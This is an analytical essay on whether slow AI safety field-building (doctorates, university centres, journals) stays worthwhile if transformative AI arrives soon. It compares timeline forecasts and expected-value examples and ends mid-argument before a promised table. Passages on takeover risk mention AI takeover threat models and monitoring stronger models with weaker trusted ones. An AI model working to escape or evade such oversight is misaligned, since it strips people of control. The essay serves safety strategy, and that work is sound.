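# Why long-horizon AI safety field-building may stay valuable even if transformative AI arrives soon

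## What long-horizon field-building is and why short timelines seem to defeat it

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. It includes technical research on how to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend and how to notice when it does not. It also includes AI governance, which deals with laws, institutions and the conduct of AI companies. Field-building is work that increases the number, skill, standing or coordination of the people who do this work. For example, testing whether a model deceives its users is direct safety research, while training the researchers who run such tests, finding them mentors or founding the journal they publish in is field-building.

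Field-building is attractive because one person's effort can bring many others into the field. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work in the field full time. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that does field-building itself, estimates in its guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* that if the courses made each of those full-time workers about 10% more likely to join, BlueDot's team of seven brought about the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, and the estimate changes in proportion to it.

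Direct research produces findings, while advocacy aims at a decision, such as a vote, an executive order or a change in one company's policy. Field-building develops people and the institutions and habits that make them effective. Plenty of work does two of these at once. A professor who spends most of the week on research may still train dozens of students, and 80,000 Hours thinks that SB-1047, a California bill on AI safety, probably gave many policymakers their first contact with the subject. 80,000 Hours also counts podcasts and published scenarios as field-building, though other people would call them advocacy. For questions about timing, it is useful to count work as field-building if most of its value comes from what newly trained, connected or respected people go on to do.

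A project is "long-horizon" here if most of its benefit comes five or more years after it starts. A doctoral programme is a clear example, because the first students need years to finish and the programme does most of its good once they supervise students of their own. A university centre has to hire, publish and earn a reputation before people outside the university take its staff's views seriously. Textbooks, journals and professional bodies are also slow to have an effect, as is a career in government, where a person may spend ten years in junior posts before making important decisions.

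In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher Toby Ord writes that a book takes about five years to have a real effect. The author has to plan it, sell it to a publisher, write it and see it into print, and readers then take another year or more to act on it. Fields take longer. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe, about ten years before the essay, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, and Ord did not know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments seek them out. Because this kind of growth compounds, it can be hard to tell in the early years whether a project will succeed.

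Some field-building is fast. MATS, a research fellowship in AI alignment, security and governance, lasts ten weeks and now takes three cohorts a year. BlueDot gives grants of up to $200,000 to people who want to switch careers into AI safety or biosecurity, and decides on applications in 12 days on average. Short timelines are a much weaker objection to programmes like these.

### The field in 2026

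The field is small and growing fast. 80,000 Hours counts a few dozen people working full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017 and more than a thousand in 2025. It attributes part of the growth to public interest in language models and much of the rest to deliberate recruitment, citing a survey in which over 60% of respondents named a specific field-building project as a major influence on their path. Two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that fellowships will train around 2,000 safety researchers in 2026 and only about 300 people for other roles. If that is right, fellowships will train roughly twice as many people in 2026 as worked full time in the whole field in 2025.

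Most of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker until recently called Open Philanthropy. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a platform for charitable grants, lists much smaller expected 2026 totals for the next-largest funders: $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, $200 million for Longview Philanthropy, $100 million each for Macroscopic and the Astralis Foundation, and $64 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

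AI safety money goes to both fast and slow work, sometimes from the same funder. Coefficient's largest safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research under Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient also gave an initial $10 million to help the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation, though the institute will presumably need years to prove itself. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that mostly supports academic research, gave about $10 million to safety projects in 2025. In the same year the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, gave $1.95 million to IASEAI, a professional association for the field. The Future of Life Institute has since paused its doctoral fellowship while it reassesses the programme,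 according to Manifund.

### The objection from short timelines

Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Superintelligence is a higher bar, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts in virtually every field. Writers set these thresholds differently, and a common mistake is to compare their forecast dates without checking which threshold each one uses. Ord's threshold, for instance, is AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

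A person's timelines are a probability distribution over the date when transformative AI arrives. Short timelines put most of the probability on the next few years, though people often mistake them for a prediction of a specific year, such as 2028. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to superintelligence. A takeoff of several years leaves people time to do useful work after AI has become very capable, while a takeoff of a few months leaves almost none.

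Many people shortened their timelines in November 2026, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports, though plenty of sceptics remain. For anyone who accepts the shorter dates, there is a simple argument against starting a doctoral programme now:

1. Long-horizon field-building pays off only after many years.
2. Transformative AI will arrive before then.
3. Work that matures after that arrival is worth nothing.
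4. Even if some value is left, other work is worth more.

So the next person or dollar should go somewhere else.

*Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2024) is the bluntest version of this argument. Jurkovic, who has led workshops on planning for short timelines, expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in about three years, and defined it as a system able to do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. Jurkovic advised readers to care only about what has to happen before that point, because "AGI can do the rest," which is nearly premise 3 as stated. Jurkovic also told people who plan to do one thing so that they can do another later to consider doing the second thing right away. A doctorate pursued for the credential is this sort of plan. Jurkovic did allow for bets on longer timelines, at a discount, and for a year or so after AGI in which people might still work alongside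 it, but doubted that the extra year changed much.

The newest version relies on premises 2 and 4. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) gives superintelligence even odds of arriving by perhaps early 2028, unless someone deliberately slows things down. Jurkovic argues that most nontechnical people in AI safety are working on projects that will not produce results within 6 to 12 months, and that they should probably drop them. They should instead press for a slowdown or a pause by lobbying the AI companies, the state of California or, if a sufficiently serious incident occurs, the federal government. Jurkovic still wants some people on alignment research in case superintelligence does come soon, but a new journal would have no place in this plan.

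Other writers agree that short timelines make long-horizon field-building less valuable, but they don't go as far as the four premises, which together are supposed to show that it is close to worthless. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) rates outreach to high school and college students as much less valuable if AI arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2035 or 2045.

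The argument needs all four premises to reach its conclusion. A university centre for AI safety might, for example, open in 2027 and expect to do most of its good from 2033 onward.

Suppose premise 1 is false, and the centre does a fair amount of good before 2033. Its professors might have enough credibility with policymakers to advise a ministry in the second year. Its reviewers might get other machine learning researchers into the habit of reporting safety tests. It might leave behind half-finished research that AI systems could complete, or students who know enough to direct automated safety research and catch its mistakes. An early arrival would then cut the centre's work short, but the work would still have some value. Each of these four possibilities is the basis of a separate argument for field-building, and all four arguments depend on premise 1 being false. They rely on a partial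 payoff, which is the value a programme yields if transformative AI arrives before the programme is complete.

Premise 2 is that transformative AI *will* arrive first. It fails if AI arrives in 2040, because the centre would have had seven good years by then. Anyone whose timelines leave a real chance of a later date therefore cannot consistently assert the premise, even if they think 2040 is unlikely.

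Premise 3 fails if people still have safety and governance work to do after the first transformative systems appear, and the centre's graduates can do it. Even Ord, who thinks this threshold is the one to plan around, claims only that plans maturing afterwards are "likely to be significantly disrupted", and a disrupted plan can still have some value.

Premise 4 hardly matters when the other three hold, because any work with positive value is better than a centre worth nothing. It matters when one of the others fails, wholly or partly, and the centre keeps some value. Without premise 4, the centre might then still be the best option. Someone could rely on premise 4 alone and claim that other work always beats university centres. That would settle the practical question, but it would be a general objection to university centres and would apply equally if AI were fifty years away.

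This suggests that a careful critic should make a weaker argument than the one in the numbered list. The first three premises need only be mostly true for the centre to lose much of its value, and a comparison with other projects can then complete the case against funding it. This argument is harder to refute than the original, and the only way to answer it is to compare the centre with whatever else the money could buy.

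### Some value, most of the value, or the best use

People who defend long-horizon field-building may be claiming that, under short timelines, it keeps some of its value, keeps most of it, or is the best use of the next person or dollar. It is easy to prove the first claim and then treat it as proof of the third.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the university centre is worth 100 units of good if it matures before transformative AI arrives and, granting premise 3, nothing if it does not. If there is a 70% chance that AI comes first, the centre's expected value (its value in each case, weighted by the chance of that case) is 0.3 × 100 = 30 units. Whether to fund it depends on what else the same money would buy. The centre is still the better purchase if the alternative is a short fellowship programme worth 20 units, but not if the programme is worth 50.

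If the chance of early arrival falls to 20%, the centre is worth 80 units. It has kept most of its value, but it is still worth less than an alternative worth 90. Whether an option keeps most of its value does not determine whether it is the best one available.

Ord's essay for Forethought gives a real example of the second conclusion. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a five-year book project keeps 80% of the value he would otherwise have assigned to it. The calculation is sound, but the 80% depends entirely on his forecast. For someone who shares Jurkovic's median of early 2028 and expects no slowdown, the same book keeps less than half of its value.

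Ord is more cautious about the third conclusion. He guesses that if a person's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after they account for timelines. The best option is often several times better than the runner-up, so it can still be the best after a large discount. But safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work more valuable today.

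*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a person's fit with a particular doctorate can easily matter more than the median forecast date for transformative AI. That seems right when the date is uncertain by a decade or more, but much less so for someone who is confident that transformative AI will arrive before they finish their thesis.

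The value of a funder's next dollar depends on what has already been funded. Coefficient Giving has set up a team to plan for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different arrival dates. Ord suspects that people already working on AI safety may be betting on an early arrival, not just hedging against it, which would leave slow projects short of money and staff. He says he isn't sure, because it is hard to know what the whole portfolio contains.

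## The chance that transformative AI arrives later than expected

The objection's second premise is that transformative AI will arrive before slow work produces results. Nobody can show that it will, and Toby Ord's essay for Forethought discusses how to plan under that uncertainty. He wrote it in March 2026, eight months before many forecasters sharply shortened their timelines. His argument could still hold even if his numbers no longer do.

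### Why Ord declines to name a date

Ord starts from the disagreement among well-informed people. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thought that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses would arrive possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of years must think it very unlikely that informed people who disagree are right. Ord thinks this is a mistake, because when equals disagree, the other person sees things more clearly about half the time.

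Individual forecasters are also much less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is among the best-known forecasters of an early arrival. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely single year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the distribution, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divides the same forecast by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later, so a plan that works only if AI arrives in the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of failing.

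Ord's own distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 years to 100 years. He repeated these figures in an interview recorded in July 2026 and explained why the recent run of AI successes does not narrow the range much. AI systems keep going from poor scores on a benchmark to near-perfect ones, but nobody knows how many more abilities they still have to master. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete, but even if that trend continues exactly, nobody knows what length of task would amount to AGI. Some of the past growth in computing power came from companies spending more and switching existing chip capacity to AI, which they cannot do forever. The largest recent gains are in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check each attempt and the model can learn from the result. Ord's example of a task without such a check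 is running a café, which an AI might have to do unprofitably a great many times before it learned how.

These are good reasons to keep a long tail on the distribution, but weaker reasons for a median as late as 2038. Ord appeals to disagreement among equals, but the forecasters have not been equally accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. On this record, averaging all the experts gives too much weight to those who underestimated progress. But Todd's scores cover only predictions about the next 18 months, and judging how much remains to be done after that is a different task.

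### Planning for the whole range

If transformative AI arrived in 2028, the world would be much like it is now, probably with the same US president and leading companies. Ord asks his readers to picture 2035 instead, in the presidential term after next. An investment bubble might have burst and ruined some of today's leading AI companies. China might have pulled ahead in chips, because American export controls gave it a reason and 13 years to build its own industry, or it might have invaded Taiwan and cut off the West's main supply. Unemployment might be in double digits, with voters ready for regulation that no legislature would pass now. People who warned about AI might also have lost credibility after years without the change they described.

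Someone who thinks transformative AI might not arrive until 2035 should be more open to plans that would not work today, and less willing to compromise their values to please whoever now runs the companies and governments. In the interview, Ord gave the example of a European alternative to an American AI programme, which would be pointless to attempt with two years left but could be the most important project of all with ten. A longer timeline also affects which kinds of field-building are most valuable, because friendly contacts in one administration lose most of their value when it leaves office, while people trained in the technical basics can go on to advise the next one.

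None of this justifies assuming a late date. Ord worries that a government minister who hears that experts are unsure will choose whichever date suits the ministry. He compares the situation to that of a town beside a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava in case it comes later. It shouldn't wait for the experts to agree, because they probably won't until the eruption is under way.

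Ord thinks governments prepare too little for an early arrival, but he suspects that people already working on AI safety prepare too little for a late one. One reply to his essay disputes this suspicion because plenty of research on AI's wider problems already assumes there will be decades to apply the results. Ord wants the overall portfolio of work to cover the range of possible dates, but he does not ask each person to hedge. He thinks people who can achieve something now should keep at it, and those with a rare chance to build an institution or rise to a position of influence over a decade should not give it up just because transformative AI might arrive first.

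Ord also warns against choosing the plan that minimises regret instead of the one that does the most good. Someone who spends five years on an institute that AI then makes irrelevant will feel like a fool, while someone who spends those years on short projects may never notice the loss of an institute that would have mattered in 2040. This difference in regret has no bearing on which choice was better in expectation. Ord says a five-year project might lose as much as half of its expected value because AI could arrive early, but that this hardly matters if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative.

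The multiples of 10 and 100 are the weak point here because Ord's examples all succeeded. They are Giving What We Can (the charity-pledge organisation he co-founded in 2009, which now has more than 10,000 members), his book *The Precipice*, and the field of AI governance. A founder choosing today has to include in the average the institutes and movements that achieved little, which makes the multiple much smaller.

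### The forecasts at the end of 2026

Since Ord wrote, several prominent forecasts have moved much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts two milestones. A company has a "Superhuman AI Researcher" when it would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the best human ones without any AI. All of the forecasters, including Kokotajlo, now think this will probably happen in 2027, provided nobody substantially slows development on purpose. They give a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which beats the best humans at virtually every task, will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given only even odds that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029.

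The main cause was a report by METR, whose staff had spent three months inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under their most aggressive model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. Their simpler extrapolations put the arrival of the automated researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

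The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in the same month. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He accepts Ord's point that AI excels where a computer can check the answer, but he thinks AI research is largely that kind of work. For example, a company can run an experiment to find out whether a change makes training more efficient.

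In a debate with Kokotajlo that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, gave a roughly 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about what happens once AI does the research but the supply of chips stays roughly fixed. Kokotajlo expects each improvement to speed up the next, probably by a lot, while Erdil thinks the evidence for such a powerful feedback loop is still thin. Lambert (2026) expresses a similar doubt in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, predicting that models will become superhuman engineers within a few years, which will make experiments far easier to run without making the models dramatically different in nature.

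Mowshowitz is between the two camps, putting the chance of the automated researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The forecasts in older surveys are much later. In February 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June, had a median of 2050. The panel was forecasting the year in which most of its members would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after AGI arrives.

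None of these thresholds exactly matches Ord's. An automated AI researcher would probably come before AI that meets his definition, and a slow takeoff could put years between them. Still, the November forecasts give a much higher probability of arrival before 2030 than Ord's distribution does. They do not rule out a late arrival, and Erdil's median is two years later than Ord's.

### A deliberate slowdown

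The AI Futures forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so anyone using it to plan a career has to account for the chance of one separately. Anthropic has already taken a small step towards slowing down. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei published the second part of an essay calling for slower AI development. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that anyone would need to copy it.

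Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That may well be true for Anthropic's position, but Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and suspects the true figure is slightly higher. The delay is so short partly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

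A waiting period would cause a longer delay. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to develop its successors, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that if every incremental improvement had to wait 60 to 90 days from January 2027, the automated AI researcher would come about two months later and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) get a similar answer for superintelligence, but they use the AI Futures Project's own model, so this is not independent confirmation. The delay is modest because researchers would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

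Delays of this size make almost no difference to a programme that needs until 2033. Only a pause of several years would help, and Lifland thinks that would probably require an international agreement, because the American lead over China is much shorter. Ord considers a US–China agreement more plausible than most people do, because he expects the dangers to become easier to see as AI improves. For long-horizon work, the chance of such an agreement matters far more than anything Anthropic has announced.

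### How large the late tail has to be

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the forecast. A six-year field-building programme starts in January 2027. It is worth 10 if it finishes before transformative AI arrives and 0 otherwise. The same people could do a one-year project instead, which is worth 4 if arrival comes by the end of 2029, 2 if it comes in 2030 to 2032, and 1 if it comes later. (These values assume that effort counts for more when AI arrives early, which is itself open to argument.)

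| Arrival by end of 2029 | 2030 to 2032 | After 2032 | Six-year programme | One-year project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 30% | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 1.0 | 3.5 |

In the top row, the programme scores 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 and the project scores 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.7. The programme scores slightly higher even though it probably comes too late. In the bottom row, it scores much lower than the project. Moving ten percentage points from the late column to the early one lowers the programme's score by 1.0 and raises the project's by 0.3. With these values, the programme scores higher only if the chance of arrival after 2032 is above roughly 28 or 29%.

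Ord's forecast easily meets that threshold. His median of 2038 puts at least half the probability after 2032, so the programme scores 5 or more and the project at most 2.5. More surprisingly, the March 2026 forecast by Kokotajlo, a leading forecaster of early arrival, meets it too. He gave a 37% probability to arrival in the presidential terms from January 2033 onward, which gives the six-year programme about 3.7 and the project no more than 2.9, so the programme was the better choice under his forecast as well.

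That is much harder to say after November. Someone at the top of the AI Futures range gives a 65% chance of arrival before 2028. For the programme to break even, they would have to place about 30 of the remaining 35 percentage points after 2032, which would be an odd belief. At the bottom of the range, with 35% before 2028, somewhat less than half of the remaining probability would have to fall after 2032. Someone who gives equal weight to the bottom row of the table and the Metaculus forecast ends up with about 30% after 2032, almost exactly the same as the top row.

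The chance of a slowdown can also change which option scores higher. Suppose the bottom row describes what happens if nobody slows AI development, and there is a 25% chance of a pause that lasts until after 2032. The programme's score then rises from 1.0 to about 3.3, and the project's falls from 3.5 to about 2.9. The two scores are equal when the chance of such a pause is about 22%.

A long-horizon programme is therefore a hedge whose value depends on how likely transformative AI is to arrive late, so its value falls as forecasts shorten. Ord's case for having *some* such programmes in the portfolio holds under most of these forecasts, but his guess about how often a slow project remains a person's best option depends much more on his median forecast of 2038.

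### Doctorates and convenient timelines

A careers adviser argued that the decision to do a doctorate depends little on timelines, based on a calculation from early 2023. A Metaculus forecast then had a median of 2027 for AGI but still gave a 41% chance that it was more than six years away. The adviser set aside a 9% chance that AGI had already arrived, and assumed that work done after AGI is worth nothing. Delaying a career by six years then leaves 41/91, or 45%, of its value, so the delay is worth it if the doctorate makes the person a little more than twice as effective. Differences in how well people suit a particular doctorate can easily be that large.

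The adviser also pointed out that the calculation undervalues doctorates. A doctoral student is closer to a junior researcher than to a pupil, and some have produced notable safety research by their second year. Some careers also require the degree, so people who skip it can't start those careers six years sooner.

The argument was sound for that forecast, but not for every forecast. If there is only a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives after graduation, a doctorate has to make the person ten times as effective to be worthwhile, and few people can expect that. One critic argued that as timelines shorten, fewer people across the field should do doctorates, and those who do should be a better fit. Fit is still the basis for choosing between applicants.

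Because the answer depends on the forecast, people can deceive themselves. A researcher who talks to newcomers in AI safety often hears them reason that they could do nothing useful if timelines were that short, so they are doing a doctorate. That doesn't follow, because they might do a lot of good in a short-timelines world through governance or outreach. The same researcher observed that forecasts keep getting shorter and advised people to allow for further shortening in advance. Todd's scores support that advice. But the Metaculus median moved later by two years in the year to February 2026, and Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later since 2023 before moving earlier again this November.

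People can also choose short timelines for convenience, because short timelines justify dropping a tedious thesis and make this month's work feel decisive. Whether someone is tempted towards short or long timelines, it helps to write down the probability of arrival after 2032 before comparing plans, and then to work out how much it would have to change to reverse the decision. In the top row of the table, where the programme wins by 0.3, shifting three percentage points from late to early arrival is enough.

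## Whether effort counts for more if AI arrives early or late

A forecast alone does not settle where effort should go. Someone who thinks arrival in 2036 is twice as likely as arrival in 2028 should still plan for 2028 if an hour of work would do three times as much good in that case. Forethought uses the word "leverage" for the amount of good a given effort does if AI arrives at a particular time. A planner has to multiply each scenario's probability by its leverage and add up the results:

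EV = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

EV is the expected value of a plan, and the subscripts stand for the periods in which transformative AI might arrive. For each period, p is the probability that AI arrives then, and L is the plan's leverage if it does. In the earlier example, L is 0, 0 and 10 for the six-year programme and 4, 2 and 1 for the one-year project. People have argued for more than a decade about whether early arrival deserves that kind of extra weight.

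### The case for weighting early arrival more heavily

Cotton-Barratt (2015) claimed in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that people should, all else being equal, prefer to work on risks that might come early, because nobody knows when each risk will arrive, extra work has diminishing returns, and more people will work on these risks in the future. If AI arrives in 2045, other people will have spent decades making it safe, and one person's work in 2027 will add little. If AI arrives in 2028, the same year of work will be a noticeable share of the total. Cotton-Barratt concluded that the world might be underinvesting in early AI scenarios, even though they were relatively unlikely, because nobody would have time to address them later.

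AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity, is also probably more likely if AI arrives early, so there is more risk to remove. Early arrival tends to go with a fast takeoff. Forethought thinks the most workable defences use weaker, trusted models to monitor and help train stronger ones, and that these defences work less well when capabilities jump. Later arrival could raise the risk in one way, because today's models learn a great deal about human values from human writing and a later kind of AI might not. Forethought still thinks the overall risk is lower if AI arrives later.

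One commenter on Ord's essay for Forethought argues that it is easier to design useful work for a world that has barely changed, and that work aimed at an early date usually remains useful if AI arrives late, while work aimed at a late date transfers less well to an early one. Ord accepts part of this case. Wiblin (2026) reports in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that Ord agrees work on early arrival is more concrete, is more neglected, and covers the period when society is least prepared, but objects to everyone making the same bet.

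### Forethought's reply

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a January 2026 Forethought note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares three dates for the full automation of AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely builds transformative AI first, mainly through better software, and capabilities then rise quickly. Governments and most industries have hardly adopted AI. The AI safety community is fairly rich from its investments in AI companies, but it probably can't spend most of the money effectively in time.

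By 2035, AI at least as good as today's will have had a decade to spread through the economy, and institutions will be more used to it. The United States will probably still lead, though China has a substantial chance of being ahead. By 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to lead. Takeoff would probably be slower still by then, so people may be able to use a lot of human-level AI labour during it.

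MacAskill and Taylor then distinguish two ways of doing good. A person can reduce the risk of takeover, or can improve the future that follows if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. The newsletter edition, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, has a formula for this in a footnote. For a given arrival date, it is:

gain = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

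P is the probability of avoiding takeover. K is the value of the future if humanity avoids takeover, on a scale where 0 is a future after takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. The subscript b marks values under some baseline, such as doing nothing, and x marks values if people make the best use of their resources. The first term is the gain from reducing takeover risk, and the second is the gain from improving the future.

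Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project raises the chance of avoiding takeover from 70% to 71%. If the future is worth 0.2 without a takeover, the project adds 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. If the future is worth 0.3, the same project adds 0.003. People who argue that early scenarios have more leverage usually compare only how much risk they could remove (Pₓ − P_b). MacAskill and Taylor's main point is that the value of a future without takeover (K_b) may also depend on when AI arrives.

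### How MacAskill and Taylor estimated the value of the future

They estimate that a future without takeover is worth 30–50% more if AI research is automated in 2035 than in 2027, and 55–90% more than in 2045. To get these figures, they assumed that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible one, and that any of several failures would prevent such a future. Each author estimated the chance of avoiding each failure, given that the world had avoided takeover and the failures above it in the table, and then multiplied the chances together.

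| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of nearly all resources by fewer than 20 people | 76 / 80 / 75% | 80.1 / 86.5 / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97 / 96 / 95% | 98.5 / 97 / 95.5% |
| Enough people in power having good enough values | 57 / 65 / 55% | 16 / 19.5 / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of moral reflection or of compromise between value systems | 50 / 55 / 40% | 34.5 / 41.6 / 40.1% |
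| Product, as published | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

In the 2027 scenario, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every rival, and a 22% chance of a coup if it does. Taylor gives China a 10% chance of gaining that advantage, with about a 50% chance of extreme concentration of power if it does. The combined risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%, which leaves the 76% in the table's top row. For 2035, Taylor lowers the American coup risk to 10% but raises China's chance of a decisive advantage to 30%, so the total risk falls only to about 20%.

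MacAskill's products are far lower than Taylor's, but only the ratios between dates matter here. The 2035 figure is 1.29 times the 2027 figure for Taylor and 1.54 times for MacAskill. The published ratios of 2035 to 2045 are 1.93 for Taylor and 1.58 for MacAskill. Taylor's 1.93 looks wrong, because the four Taylor entries for 2045 multiply to about 0.16 rather than 0.14, a larger gap than rounding can explain. With the corrected product, Taylor's ratio is about 1.75, so the top of the 55–90% range is probably too high.

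The note attributes the lower value in 2027 mainly to extreme concentration of power, and the lower value in 2045 mainly to the influence of authoritarian governments such as China's. The top row of the table accounts for little of either difference. Taylor's move from 76% to 80% raises the product by only 5%. Most of the difference comes from the two rows about values and reflection, which also depend partly on concentrated power and Chinese influence. Taylor calls the numbers in both rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is especially unsure about reflection. MacAskill also gives some weight to the idea that only people who already lean towards utilitarianism have good enough values, which many readers will reject.

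MacAskill and Taylor describe their work as a rough research note. They initially expected later arrival to mean a better future, but became much less sure after considering China's growing chance of leading. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. The estimates are therefore too fragile to show that a 2035 arrival is better. Still, the estimates make it hard to claim that early scenarios have more leverage without considering what happens after humanity avoids takeover.

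### Different advice for researchers and funders

On these estimates, and ignoring which date is more likely, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should focus on 2027 only if they could cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could do this. If transformative AI is only a year or two away, skilled people are scarcer than money because new projects have no time to grow or train recruits.

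MacAskill and Taylor suggest that funders who want to prevent AI takeover should focus on scenarios where transformative AI arrives closer to 2035. It is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well before the end of 2027, and much easier over eight years. They also expect much of this effort to come from the effective altruism community, which they estimate has grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued for eight years, its resources would be between two and six times as large. For work on improving a future without takeover, they tentatively suggest focusing on 2045, because humanity is more likely to have avoided takeover by then. They are unsure whether a later date would make that future easier or harder to improve, since people would understand the problem better but would probably have less influence over whoever was building the AI.

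Several kinds of field-building do badly in the 2027 scenario. Besides outreach to students, the note lists supporting candidates in state or junior national offices, who need years to reach more powerful positions, and building a strong AI safety community in China. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques do best in that scenario.

The advice to funders only partly supports long-horizon field-building. One reason to expect money to achieve more in 2035 is that a slower takeoff might let funders hire huge numbers of equally skilled AI researchers without having to train anyone. A funder persuaded by that argument might save the money instead of founding a university centre. But the note also lists launching organisations and training researchers among the things that more time makes possible, which favours founding the centre.

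### The example with leverage included

In the earlier example, the six-year programme scored 3.0 and the one-year project 2.7 under the forecast with a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2029. Now suppose that results in the early world count 1.5 times as much. The project's leverage there rises from 4 to 6, and its score becomes 0.5 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.7. The programme produces nothing in the early world, so its score stays at 3.0 and the project now ranks higher. A multiplier of 1.15 would produce a tie.

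The original values favoured early work, so the extra 1.5 has to represent something they left out. Anyone who thinks those values already account for neglect and higher risk should not count the same advantage twice.

Forethought's estimates can reverse the order again. The table below keeps the same forecast but multiplies results after 2032 by the ratios of 1.29 and 1.54. This assumes that every late arrival comes around 2035.

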